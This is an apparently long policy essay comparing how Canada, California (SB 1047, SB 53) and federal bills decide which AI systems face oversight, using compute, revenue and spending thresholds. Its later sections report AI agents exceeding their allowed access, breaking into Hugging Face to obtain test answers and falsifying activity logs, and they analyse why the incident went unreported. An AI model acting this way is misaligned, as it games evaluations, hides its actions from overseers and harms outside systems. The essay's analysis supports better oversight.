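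A signed summary makes a particular official responsible, but it is still the department's own account. If the department wrongly decided that the directive didn't cover a system, nobody would write a summary for it. To find such systems, the Secretariat would need to compare the assessments with an independent list, such as a list of software purchases or of requests for access to client records.

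The Secretariat also planned to publish a yearly overview of what departments report. The overview would be most useful if it gave the number of systems at each level. If nearly all of them were at Level I, peer review would rarely happen.

There is better evidence that departments update the assessments they do publish. The Open Government Portal (2024) lists an assessment of the border agency's Remote Reporting programme, which uses a smartphone app and facial recognition. The agency released it in November 2024 and changed the record in February 2026. The immigration department released an assessment of a model for study permit extensions in November 2025 and changed the record in March 2026 (Open Government Portal, 2025). A spending threshold has no equivalent, because a project normally crosses it once, and a later change in how officials use the software may cost nothing.

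### The burden on a small project

Checking whether a project costs more than A$5 million takes a minute, and teams with projects below that threshold have nothing more to do. Canada's questionnaire takes longer. The current version has 106 questions, up from 85 in the Secretariat's older edition.

The assessment takes more work than filling in the form. The Secretariat recommends using a team with expertise in the service, the data and the system, and the department must also consult its lawyers and privacy office. The department must then publish the result in English and French, and repeat the assessment when the system changes.

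Suppose all this takes ten working days at C$600 a day, or C$6,000. That is 12% of the budget for a C$50,000 tool, but less than 0.1% for a C$8 million one. By the review test used earlier, if the work prevents half of the expected harm, it pays for itself once that harm reaches C$12,000, the equivalent of six people each wrongly losing C$2,000. Almost any tool that decides on benefits could do that much damage, but a tool that helps rank 40 applications for small grants might not.

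A small project that affects nobody's rights requires almost none of this work. The A$8 million scheduling tool would not need the questionnaire at all, because booking a meeting room is not an administrative decision. Canada's rule therefore places the burden on small tools that affect people, unlike a spending threshold, which places it on every large project.

A shorter form, like the one New South Wales now uses, would make the burden on small teams easier to justify. But outsiders could spot problems in the Employment Insurance assessment because its answers contradicted each other, and a form with fewer questions would give them fewer chances to find such contradictions.

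## California's compute and revenue lines for frontier models

Canada's questionnaire covers a particular decision, such as whether to recalculate someone's unemployment benefit. The developer of a general-purpose AI model could not fill it in, because customers will use the model for thousands of decisions the developer doesn't know about. For these models, California instead uses the developer's resources to trigger oversight.

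State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on frontier models, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Both set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which would cost roughly $190 million at October 2026 prices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second.

### SB 1047's two lines

According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, a model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million. Developers had to calculate the cost using the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so a company with its own chips could not avoid coverage by citing its low internal costs.

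The $100 million cost line was added in a later amendment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that it was added in response to critics who expected the compute line of 10^26 FLOP to cover more and more ordinary models as computing got cheaper. The cost line would have made no difference in 2026, because a training run that reached the compute line would have cost more than $100 million anyway. At 4×10^14 useful operations a second per H100 chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs less than $100 million only if each chip rents for less than about $1.44 an hour. In October 2026, rents were almost twice that.

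A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained the finished model further on new data) could also become responsible for a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. If it spent that much but used less compute, the result counted as a "derivative" of the original. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million fell into neither category, although removing a model's safeguards can take very little training. However, the original developer had to consider such changes in its tests.

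Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year.

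The fines also depended on spending. They could reach 10% of the model's compute cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis comparing the two bills for legislators. For a $190 million training run, the maximum fines would be $19 million and $57 million.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that the key question was whether cost and computation should set the threshold, or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

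This was a little unfair to SB 1047, which used both spending and potential consequences as tests. Developers had to check a model for danger if it met the compute and cost thresholds, and whether they could release it depended on what they found. But the bill did require a shutdown switch and a yearly audit for every covered model, however harmless.

Newsom argued that the bill would give the public "a false sense of security" because it would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. He wanted the law to consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

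Those questions are useful for Idaho's budget formula or Revenue NSW's bank orders, but much less so for the harms in SB 1047. When someone asks an ordinary chatbot how to make a pathogen more contagious, the chatbot needs no sensitive data and makes no decision about anyone. One law also doesn't have to cover everything. Newsom noted in the same message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

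Newsom's point about small models is harder to answer, but his veto removed the proposed scrutiny of large models without adding any for small ones. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the choice as one between requiring developers to build the most capable models safely and letting them build unsafe ones, with restrictions coming later.

### What SB 53 requires at each line

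SB 53 dropped the training-cost threshold, kept the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and added one based on revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model above the compute threshold, or has started a training run intended to exceed it. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and bears most of the law's duties.

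| Duty | Above 10^26 FLOP | Also above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Report when releasing a model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | None | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Models used inside the company | None | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
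| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Fines under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, a frontier developer below the revenue line must publish which languages its model supports, but doesn't have to disclose anything about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. It must also report critical incidents, though the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

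The revenue line's stated purpose is to identify "well-resourced" developers. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford the paperwork but a poor one to whose model is dangerous, and a laboratory that raises $5 billion from investors and sells nothing has no revenue. Classification also lags behind revenue, so a company that earns $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028.

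Legislators first added the revenue line at $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly committee. They later raised it to $500 million, which the committee's later analysis lists among several concessions to the bill's opponents. Other concessions removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, about half a percent of the cost of a $190 million training run.

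Another concession took away the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the California Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, and only the legislature can make them. The department invited comments until June 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. Under the law, the department must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. These are the main strengths of spend-based triggers. The department must also reflect the scientific literature, but the law's list of factors does not include how well a definition tracks danger.

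### Consequences inside a compute rule

What developers must look for under SB 53 is defined by consequences. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
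- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Losses from a frontier model running a scheme like Robodebt would not meet this narrow definition, however large the total, because they would not come from one incident. The definition also excludes a fall in a company's share price and information that people can already find elsewhere.

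The safety framework adds a capability trigger. Each large developer must explain how it sets thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it checks whether a model has reached them, and what it does when one has. SB 53 therefore selects companies by compute and revenue, but lets each company decide which abilities are too dangerous. This is again self-assessment, but the company must publish its standard and can be fined for breaking it.

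Consequences also determine which incidents a developer must report. Most of the categories require someone to have been hurt, so a serious warning sign that hurt no one may not qualify. In 2026, a state official said that a break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

SB 53 requires little that is new from companies already at the frontier. Anthropic, which supported the bill, said the requirements would formalise practices that the company and many competitors already followed. The law is therefore easy for these companies to obey, and its main benefit is to stop them from quietly abandoning those practices.

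### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says SB 53 inspired them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and lacks whistleblower protections, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The industry group CCIA found that a version of New York's bill set its threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries. That is about twice California's number, so the bill would cover fewer events, which would limit the usefulness of its shorter deadline.

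States have also considered different spending lines. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a proposal that would cover some smaller models if they cost at least $5 million to build. The paper warns that companies will struggle to comply if every state defines frontier models differently.

### Why the uses are hard to know in advance

A consequence-based trigger for a frontier model would need some description of how people will use it. But a model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal break in, and the developer may not be able to tell which a customer intends. People also find new uses after release, often by connecting the model to other software.

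Some of the danger arises before any customer uses the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a tendency to deceive would probably develop during training, and customers could rarely detect it or do anything about it. A thief could also steal the model before release, or the developer could use it internally, where no customer or agency would fill in a form.

Lawmakers could instead list every kind of use that matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a Texas bill, HB 1709, to show how broadly such rules can apply. The bill required impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to services and opportunities, including jobs. Under a broad reading, a small business that advertises a vacancy on social media would need to assess the algorithm that determines who sees the ad, although the business knows nothing about how it works.

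The Texas example is a better argument against vague drafting than against regulating uses. Canada limits its rule to government decisions about people's rights and interests, which leaves out a great deal. But Canada's approach works because someone knows what the decision is. SB 53 avoids having to predict every use by naming a few terrible outcomes.

### The case for compute as a first filter

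A regulator that doesn't know how models will be used still has to decide which ones to examine. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published shortly after the veto, argues for starting with the models that used the most compute. It focuses on "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models don't have yet but may soon gain. New abilities had tended to appear first in the largest models, and competing models of each generation had used similar amounts of compute. A regulator could therefore set a line just above the current generation, test any model that crosses it, and raise the line if the tests find nothing dangerous.

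*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives an example of why developers should test before they see signs of trouble. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached around 2×10^22 FLOP, when their scores rose well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps partly reflect how tests are scored, since an almost correct sum gets no marks. But for a dangerous task, whether the model gets the whole thing right may be what matters.

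Compute is also known before training, and outsiders can check it. But nobody knows how many users a model has until after its release, which is too late if the danger is that someone will steal it or use it to make a weapon.

Newsom wanted rules based on actual risk, but measuring risk requires testing, and Transformer's strongest point is that testing is expensive. If a thorough set of dangerous-capability tests cost $200,000, testing 2,000 new models a year would cost $400 million, while testing only the 20 largest would cost $4 million. Start-ups would pay much of the difference, mostly for tests confirming that their models are harmless.

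Regulators in other fields reason the same way. Heim and Koessler note that the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. They want regulators to use compute as a similar first check, but think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, since a problem like discrimination in hiring calls for rules about hiring.

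Using a compute filter to choose the right models achieves little, though, if the second stage of review is weak. In the environmental example, an agency sets the procedure for that stage. Under SB 53, the developer assesses its own model and may decide how much to involve outsiders. SB 1047 would at least have required an auditor.

### What a compute line misses

AI researcher Sara Hooker published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. Heim and Koessler summarise it as questioning whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warning that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They reply that the critique lacks nuance about the purpose of the thresholds, which act as a filter and so don't have to measure risk precisely. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

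In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding, and it improved further when given more time to reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that its small version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's line but could outperform many frontier models in those subjects. Other leading developers soon copied the method.

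SB 53 partly accounts for this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. But later training can improve a model far more than its compute suggests. Suppose a developer uses 5×10^25 FLOP for initial training and 1×10^25 for reinforcement learning, for a total well below the 10^26 threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after initial training can have the same effect as multiplying the initial training compute by 5 to 20. Even at the low end, this model would perform like one with 2.5×10^26 FLOP of initial training.

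Transformer suggests counting the compute a model uses to answer questions, or adding a rule for models with similar abilities to those above the compute line. The second would cover o1-mini, but applying it would require testing models' abilities, and the reason for using compute was to avoid such tests.

Even the count itself is open to argument. Take a hypothetical model with 8×10^25 FLOP of initial training and 1.5×10^25 of reinforcement learning, whose developer also used 1×10^25 to generate artificial training data:

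| What counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only, as Heim and Koessler propose | 8×10^25 | No |
| Plus reinforcement learning, as in SB 53 | 9.5×10^25 | No |
| Plus artificial data, as the EU's AI Act suggests | 1.05×10^26 | Yes |

SB 53 doesn't mention artificial data, so the developer in this example could defend leaving it out without lying. This could happen even if Transformer is right that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

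Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method is not critical because training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the gap between the lowest and highest totals in the table amounts to less than three months' growth. They are right that a leading developer's next model will probably cross the line under any method. But the ambiguity matters for models close to the line, whose developers have the most reason to choose a favourable method.

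Outsiders cannot easily check whether a model crosses California's compute line, because the report that SB 53 requires at release does not have to include training compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, cited outside estimates that a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, were already above 10^26 FLOP. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* stated that the line was several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. Carnegie's account is more plausible, since the law's line is only ten times the EU's. But two respected institutions would not disagree this much about whom the law covers if its trigger were as easy to verify as its defenders claim. In August 2026, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local.

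### The cliff and the moving line

Any fixed line treats some models differently even though they are practically the same. A model trained with 1.01×10^26 FLOP brings its developer under the law, but one trained with 9.9×10^25 does not. How much a developer gains by staying below the line depends on the duties above it. Under SB 1047, those duties included audits and a shutdown switch, backed by potentially large fines, so a developer had good reason to stop just short. Under SB 53, a small developer that crosses the compute line must publish a page of basic facts, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The larger increase in duties now comes at $500 million in revenue, when a developer must write a safety framework, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid that.

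Deciding where the line should move as technology improves is harder. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned in its comments on the California expert group's draft report that a fixed threshold could eventually both cover large models that experience has shown to be harmless and miss small ones that have become dangerous.

A compute threshold that follows the frontier has to rise about fourfold a year, while one that marks a fixed level of ability has to fall as better methods let developers reach that ability with less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research suggesting that better methods have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If both thresholds started at 10^26 FLOP, after three years the first would be at 6.4×10^27 and the second at about 6×10^24, about a thousand times lower.

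Regulators can set a threshold to capture models at the frontier or models above a given level of risk, but one number cannot do both. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so its yearly review is more likely to raise the compute threshold than to lower it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but not replace compute with another measure. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis, critics feared that this inflexibility would make the bill obsolete.

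### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models instead of trying to pick out dangerous ones. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the number is only an illustration.

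Their main reason is that many dangers do not come from a single model. A company could fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It could run hundreds of small models together, none of them above a compute line. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

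A company trigger also stays useful longer, since the list of leading developers changes more slowly than their training methods. It avoids giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their models, which they would have if a law applied only once they found one.

LawAI argues that, for now, compute combined with other measures is a better threshold than anything based on the developer, because it best combines clear measurement with a link to risk. This seems right for a rule that requires tests of a particular model, since one can't tell from a company's research budget which of its models need testing. But a threshold based on the company better fits most of SB 53's main duties, which concern how the company manages risk, protects its models and treats employees who raise concerns.

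SB 53 already uses a financial threshold based on revenue, but research spending would be a better choice. It would cover a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales, and it can be based on the current year's plans as well as last year's accounts. The total would still be open to dispute, since a large technology company could label some of its AI work as something else. But auditors check research spending, which they do not usually do for training compute.

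Michigan has considered a rule based on spending, not compute. According to Reason Foundation, its House Bill 4668 covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill in December 2026 that would target the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A ranking never becomes outdated, because there are always five laboratories at the top, but someone has to measure which are the fastest, and the sixth may be almost as fast.

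The table applies four of these rules to hypothetical developers, using October 2026 prices for SB 1047's cost line.

| Developer and model | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Michigan's bill | $1 billion research line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with $10 billion in revenue and $8 billion in AI research; model of 3×10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes, all duties | Yes | Yes |
| Same company; small reasoning model of 4×10^25 FLOP | No | Not for this model | Company covered | Company covered |
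| Start-up with no revenue and $600 million in AI research; model of 2×10^26 FLOP | Yes | Basic duties only | Yes | No |
| Laboratory with $20 million in AI research; specialised model of 10^24 FLOP | No | No | No | No |

The second row is the best evidence for a company trigger. SB 53's safety framework has to cover only models above the compute line, so a company can be fully subject to the law and still release a highly capable small model without the risk summary required for larger ones. In the third row, the $1 billion line does worse than SB 1047, although a lower threshold would fix that.

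None of the four rules covers the small laboratory, because they all depend on the developer's resources. Covering it would require a different kind of rule, perhaps a few questions for every developer about what data its model was trained on and what the model can design, with tests only for those whose answers raise concern. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk", but left them to a future law.

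## The Hugging Face intrusion and strong models below the 10^26 line

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The law was meant to alert the state to models that evade their developers' control, but the state office that receives such reports said OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion.

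SB 53 requires a report only if an incident fits a narrow definition of harm and the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the intrusion was exempt because it did not fit the harm definition, a consequence-based trigger failed, and changing the compute line would not have helped. If it was exempt because the model fell below the compute line, a spend-based trigger failed, since the model was still able to attack another company.

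### The intrusion

OpenAI's agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test in June and July 2026, Mission Local reports. They gained internet access that OpenAI had not given them, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and the agents falsified parts of their activity logs. There are no reports of deaths or injuries.

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion in July. It also let two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done, and the groups published their findings in late August. OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, so the public knows much less about the company's conduct than about the agents' behavior.

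Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

On 10 August, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold". It is unclear from his statement which threshold he meant.

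The text of the law, in AGORA's copy, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Here is how the intrusion compares with each:

| Incident | Harm the law requires | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Nowhere near |
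| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

Only the deception clause might have applied. The agents falsified logs, which developers use to monitor their models. Read literally, the law's exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" would not excuse OpenAI, because "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, and the evaluation in which the intrusion began was a test of hacking. Mission Local describes the law more loosely, as covering incidents outside an evaluation, and state officials may have read it that way too.

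The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to apply. OpenAI could argue that a break-in for test answers is weak evidence about the risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A critic could reply that the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as two routes to catastrophe, and that the agents did both. The critic's argument seems stronger, but the law doesn't define a "material" increase in risk, so an official could reasonably disagree.

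For reporting to be mandatory, all four kinds of incident must also involve a model above 10^26 FLOP. Below that line, the law only encourages developers to report. OpenAI's models may well have been above it, but outsiders can't check. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a guess that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably used about 1.3×10^27 FLOP and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 possibly did too. This guess isn't enough evidence to decide whether a company has broken the law.

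A report was due only if both conditions held, which leaves four possibilities:

| | Incident met the harm definition | Incident did not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model above 10^26 FLOP** | OpenAI should have reported, and the state was wrong | The harm definition was the cause |
| **Model below 10^26 FLOP** | The compute line was the cause | Both were, and changing only one would not have helped |

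The harm definition was probably the cause, because the Office of Emergency Services commented on the type of incident rather than the size of the model. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company.

Other officials were less clear. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's "thresholds" for incident reports when the law passed. She could have meant thresholds for compute or for danger.

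Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, points to the compute line instead. He says California's own review of its AI safety law, published in November, identified the law's reliance on that line as the problem. Both accounts could be right if the model was below the line and the harm was too minor to be reportable. The reviewers may also have been considering the law's general reach, since lowering the compute line would not make a loss of control reportable when nobody gets hurt.

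One relevant duty in SB 53 doesn't depend on injury. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" when the company uses the model internally. If OpenAI's model was above the compute line and the company broke its framework, the state could seek a fine, although a framework that commits the company to little is harder to break.

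### Frontier models below the line

Another statement by McCandlish is stronger evidence against the compute line. In early December 2026, he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP and that some of them advanced the frontier.

Anthropic's statement that SB 53 does not count some of the company's leading models as frontier models is better evidence than an outside estimate, because Anthropic knows how much compute it used. The company has an interest here because it has proposed a lower line. But a lower line would also add to its own duties, and the statement is a little embarrassing for a supporter of the law.

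Models below the 10^26 line are exempt from SB 53's incident reports as well as its safety framework and transparency report. If one of Anthropic's models below the line broke into a hospital's computers and patients died, Anthropic would have no duty under SB 53 to report it. The incident would already easily meet the law's definition of harm, so widening that definition would make no difference.

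Legislators left this gap deliberately. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns, so an earlier version of the bill had covered some of those models. At the time, the exclusion could be seen as relief for companies whose models were behind the frontier. By the end of 2026, it also exempted models at the frontier, because developers had learned to get more ability from the same compute.

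Compute can still be a useful guide despite McCandlish's statement. He was describing only "most" of the year's Claude models, so others could be far above the line, and we can't learn anything from his statement about the model in the Hugging Face intrusion. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The line could therefore cover more and more ordinary models while still missing some of the strongest ones.

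### A line of 10^25 for large developers

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, the same one the EU uses. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that this would cover start-ups.

Sacks's objection would hold for a 10^25 FLOP line that applied to every developer, because many start-ups can raise the roughly $19 million that such a training run costs. But if "large" keeps its meaning under SB 53, the line would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with a $19 million model and $5 million in revenue would have no new duties. The objection would then apply only to young companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford to write a safety framework.

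Sacks might still worry that legislators would lower the revenue line later. That is possible, although in 2025 they raised it.

However, because the proposal would still rely on a revenue threshold, a rich newcomer with no sales could train a strong model with 5×10^25 FLOP and remain outside the law.

The lower number would also become outdated. The research cited earlier suggests that better methods have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold in about 30 months. President Biden's executive order set its line at 10^26 in October 2023, so by the spring of 2026 a developer could have reached the same level of ability with about 10^25. Anthropic's number would roughly restore the level of ability that 10^26 originally represented, but another 30 months at the same rate would undo the change.

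Lawmakers could move the compute line every year. SB 53 already requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates, and Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated". But a moving line would make planning harder. If the state lowered the line during a four-month training run, a developer might start below it and finish above it. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the line in force when training began, as SB 1047 did with the price of compute. Yearly changes would still not cover the Hugging Face intrusion if the law's definition of harm excluded it.

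### Counting incidents before anyone gets hurt

In August 2026, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request is welcome, but expanded safeguards would help the state learn of such an intrusion only if the law also defined reportable incidents more broadly.

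The simplest change would be to delete the words about death and injury from the loss-of-control clause. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, because the same mistake can be harmless one day and fatal the next. Waiting for an injury is an especially poor rule for AI agents, which can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices.

The Office of Emergency Services reasonably argues that not every security incident at an AI company should be reported to it. Agents often do small things that nobody asked for, such as editing the wrong file. A narrower rule could require a report whenever a model enters a system outside the company without permission, whether or not it causes damage. If that happened 50 times a year across the industry and each report took $20,000 of staff time, the total would be $1 million a year, a very small expense for the industry.

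Ziosi and colleagues list better reporting of serious incidents among California's next tasks. They describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks to improve later laws. By that standard, the law failed seriously in the case of the intrusion, which was the kind of evidence the state had wanted to collect. The legislature wrote in the law that timely reports let the government respond when dangerous abilities emerge.

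California's review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes much further. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts, and Newsom announced it on 18 November. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that:

- the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers
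- independent testers check models during training, development and deployment
- companies report more kinds of safety incidents
- companies have verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state be able to order a shutdown in an emergency
- the state be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

This reverses several concessions in SB 53 and brings back the shutdown requirement and outside checks from the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The incident reporting addresses the harm definition, and standards for "all" developers would make the compute threshold much less important.

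The state probably won't test every model equally. A university group that trains a small model to sort photographs of beetles doesn't need independent testers at every stage. The regulator will need some trigger for deciding which developers face full testing, and compute may return as one part of it. It would be sensible to combine a light standard for everyone with heavier testing above a line. But if the standards didn't specify which small models need closer scrutiny, a cheap and dangerous model would again escape it.

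California might act soon. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. Newsom had also recently signed two laws that prepare for outside testing. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

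### The federal bills

In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft kept the 10^26 FLOP line but, unlike the state laws, also included a minimum revenue in its definition of a "frontier developer". The draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the states' in some respects and narrower in others.

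Under the revenue condition, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have trained a frontier model without any duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without selling a product.

The bill that followed in July, the FRONTIER Act, closes most of that hole. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

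| Tier | Condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report with risk assessments; incident reports |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Safety framework; yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

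Measuring development spending as well as revenue improves on SB 53. But a developer must meet both conditions to leave the lowest tier, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion and sells nothing would not be required to have a safety framework or an audit. It would still have to publish its risk assessments, which SB 53 does not require of a developer with little revenue.

The incident definition also improves on SB 53. It includes loss of control without mentioning death or injury, so the Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly have qualified if the model was above 10^26. The bill's timing was partly related to the intrusion. In a statement released by Rep. Trahan's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin said an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A developer that failed to report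 could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day delay could cost $30 million.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models because of the intrusion, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Containment rules would address the problem before a model is ready for release, whereas reporting an escape doesn't prevent it.

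The bill's worst feature is that a federal official could "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but, as far as the summary shows, couldn't lower them. That would make sense if only the largest models were dangerous. But if McCandlish is right that models below the 10^26 line can advance the frontier, the official might need to lower the line and would have to ask Congress to do it.

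States could not have filled the gap either. The July version of the bill would stop them from placing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. California probably could not have adopted Anthropic's 10^25 line or the wider reporting in its own review. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan released a revised bill in November that makes the federal rules a minimum. That should leave states more room to go further.

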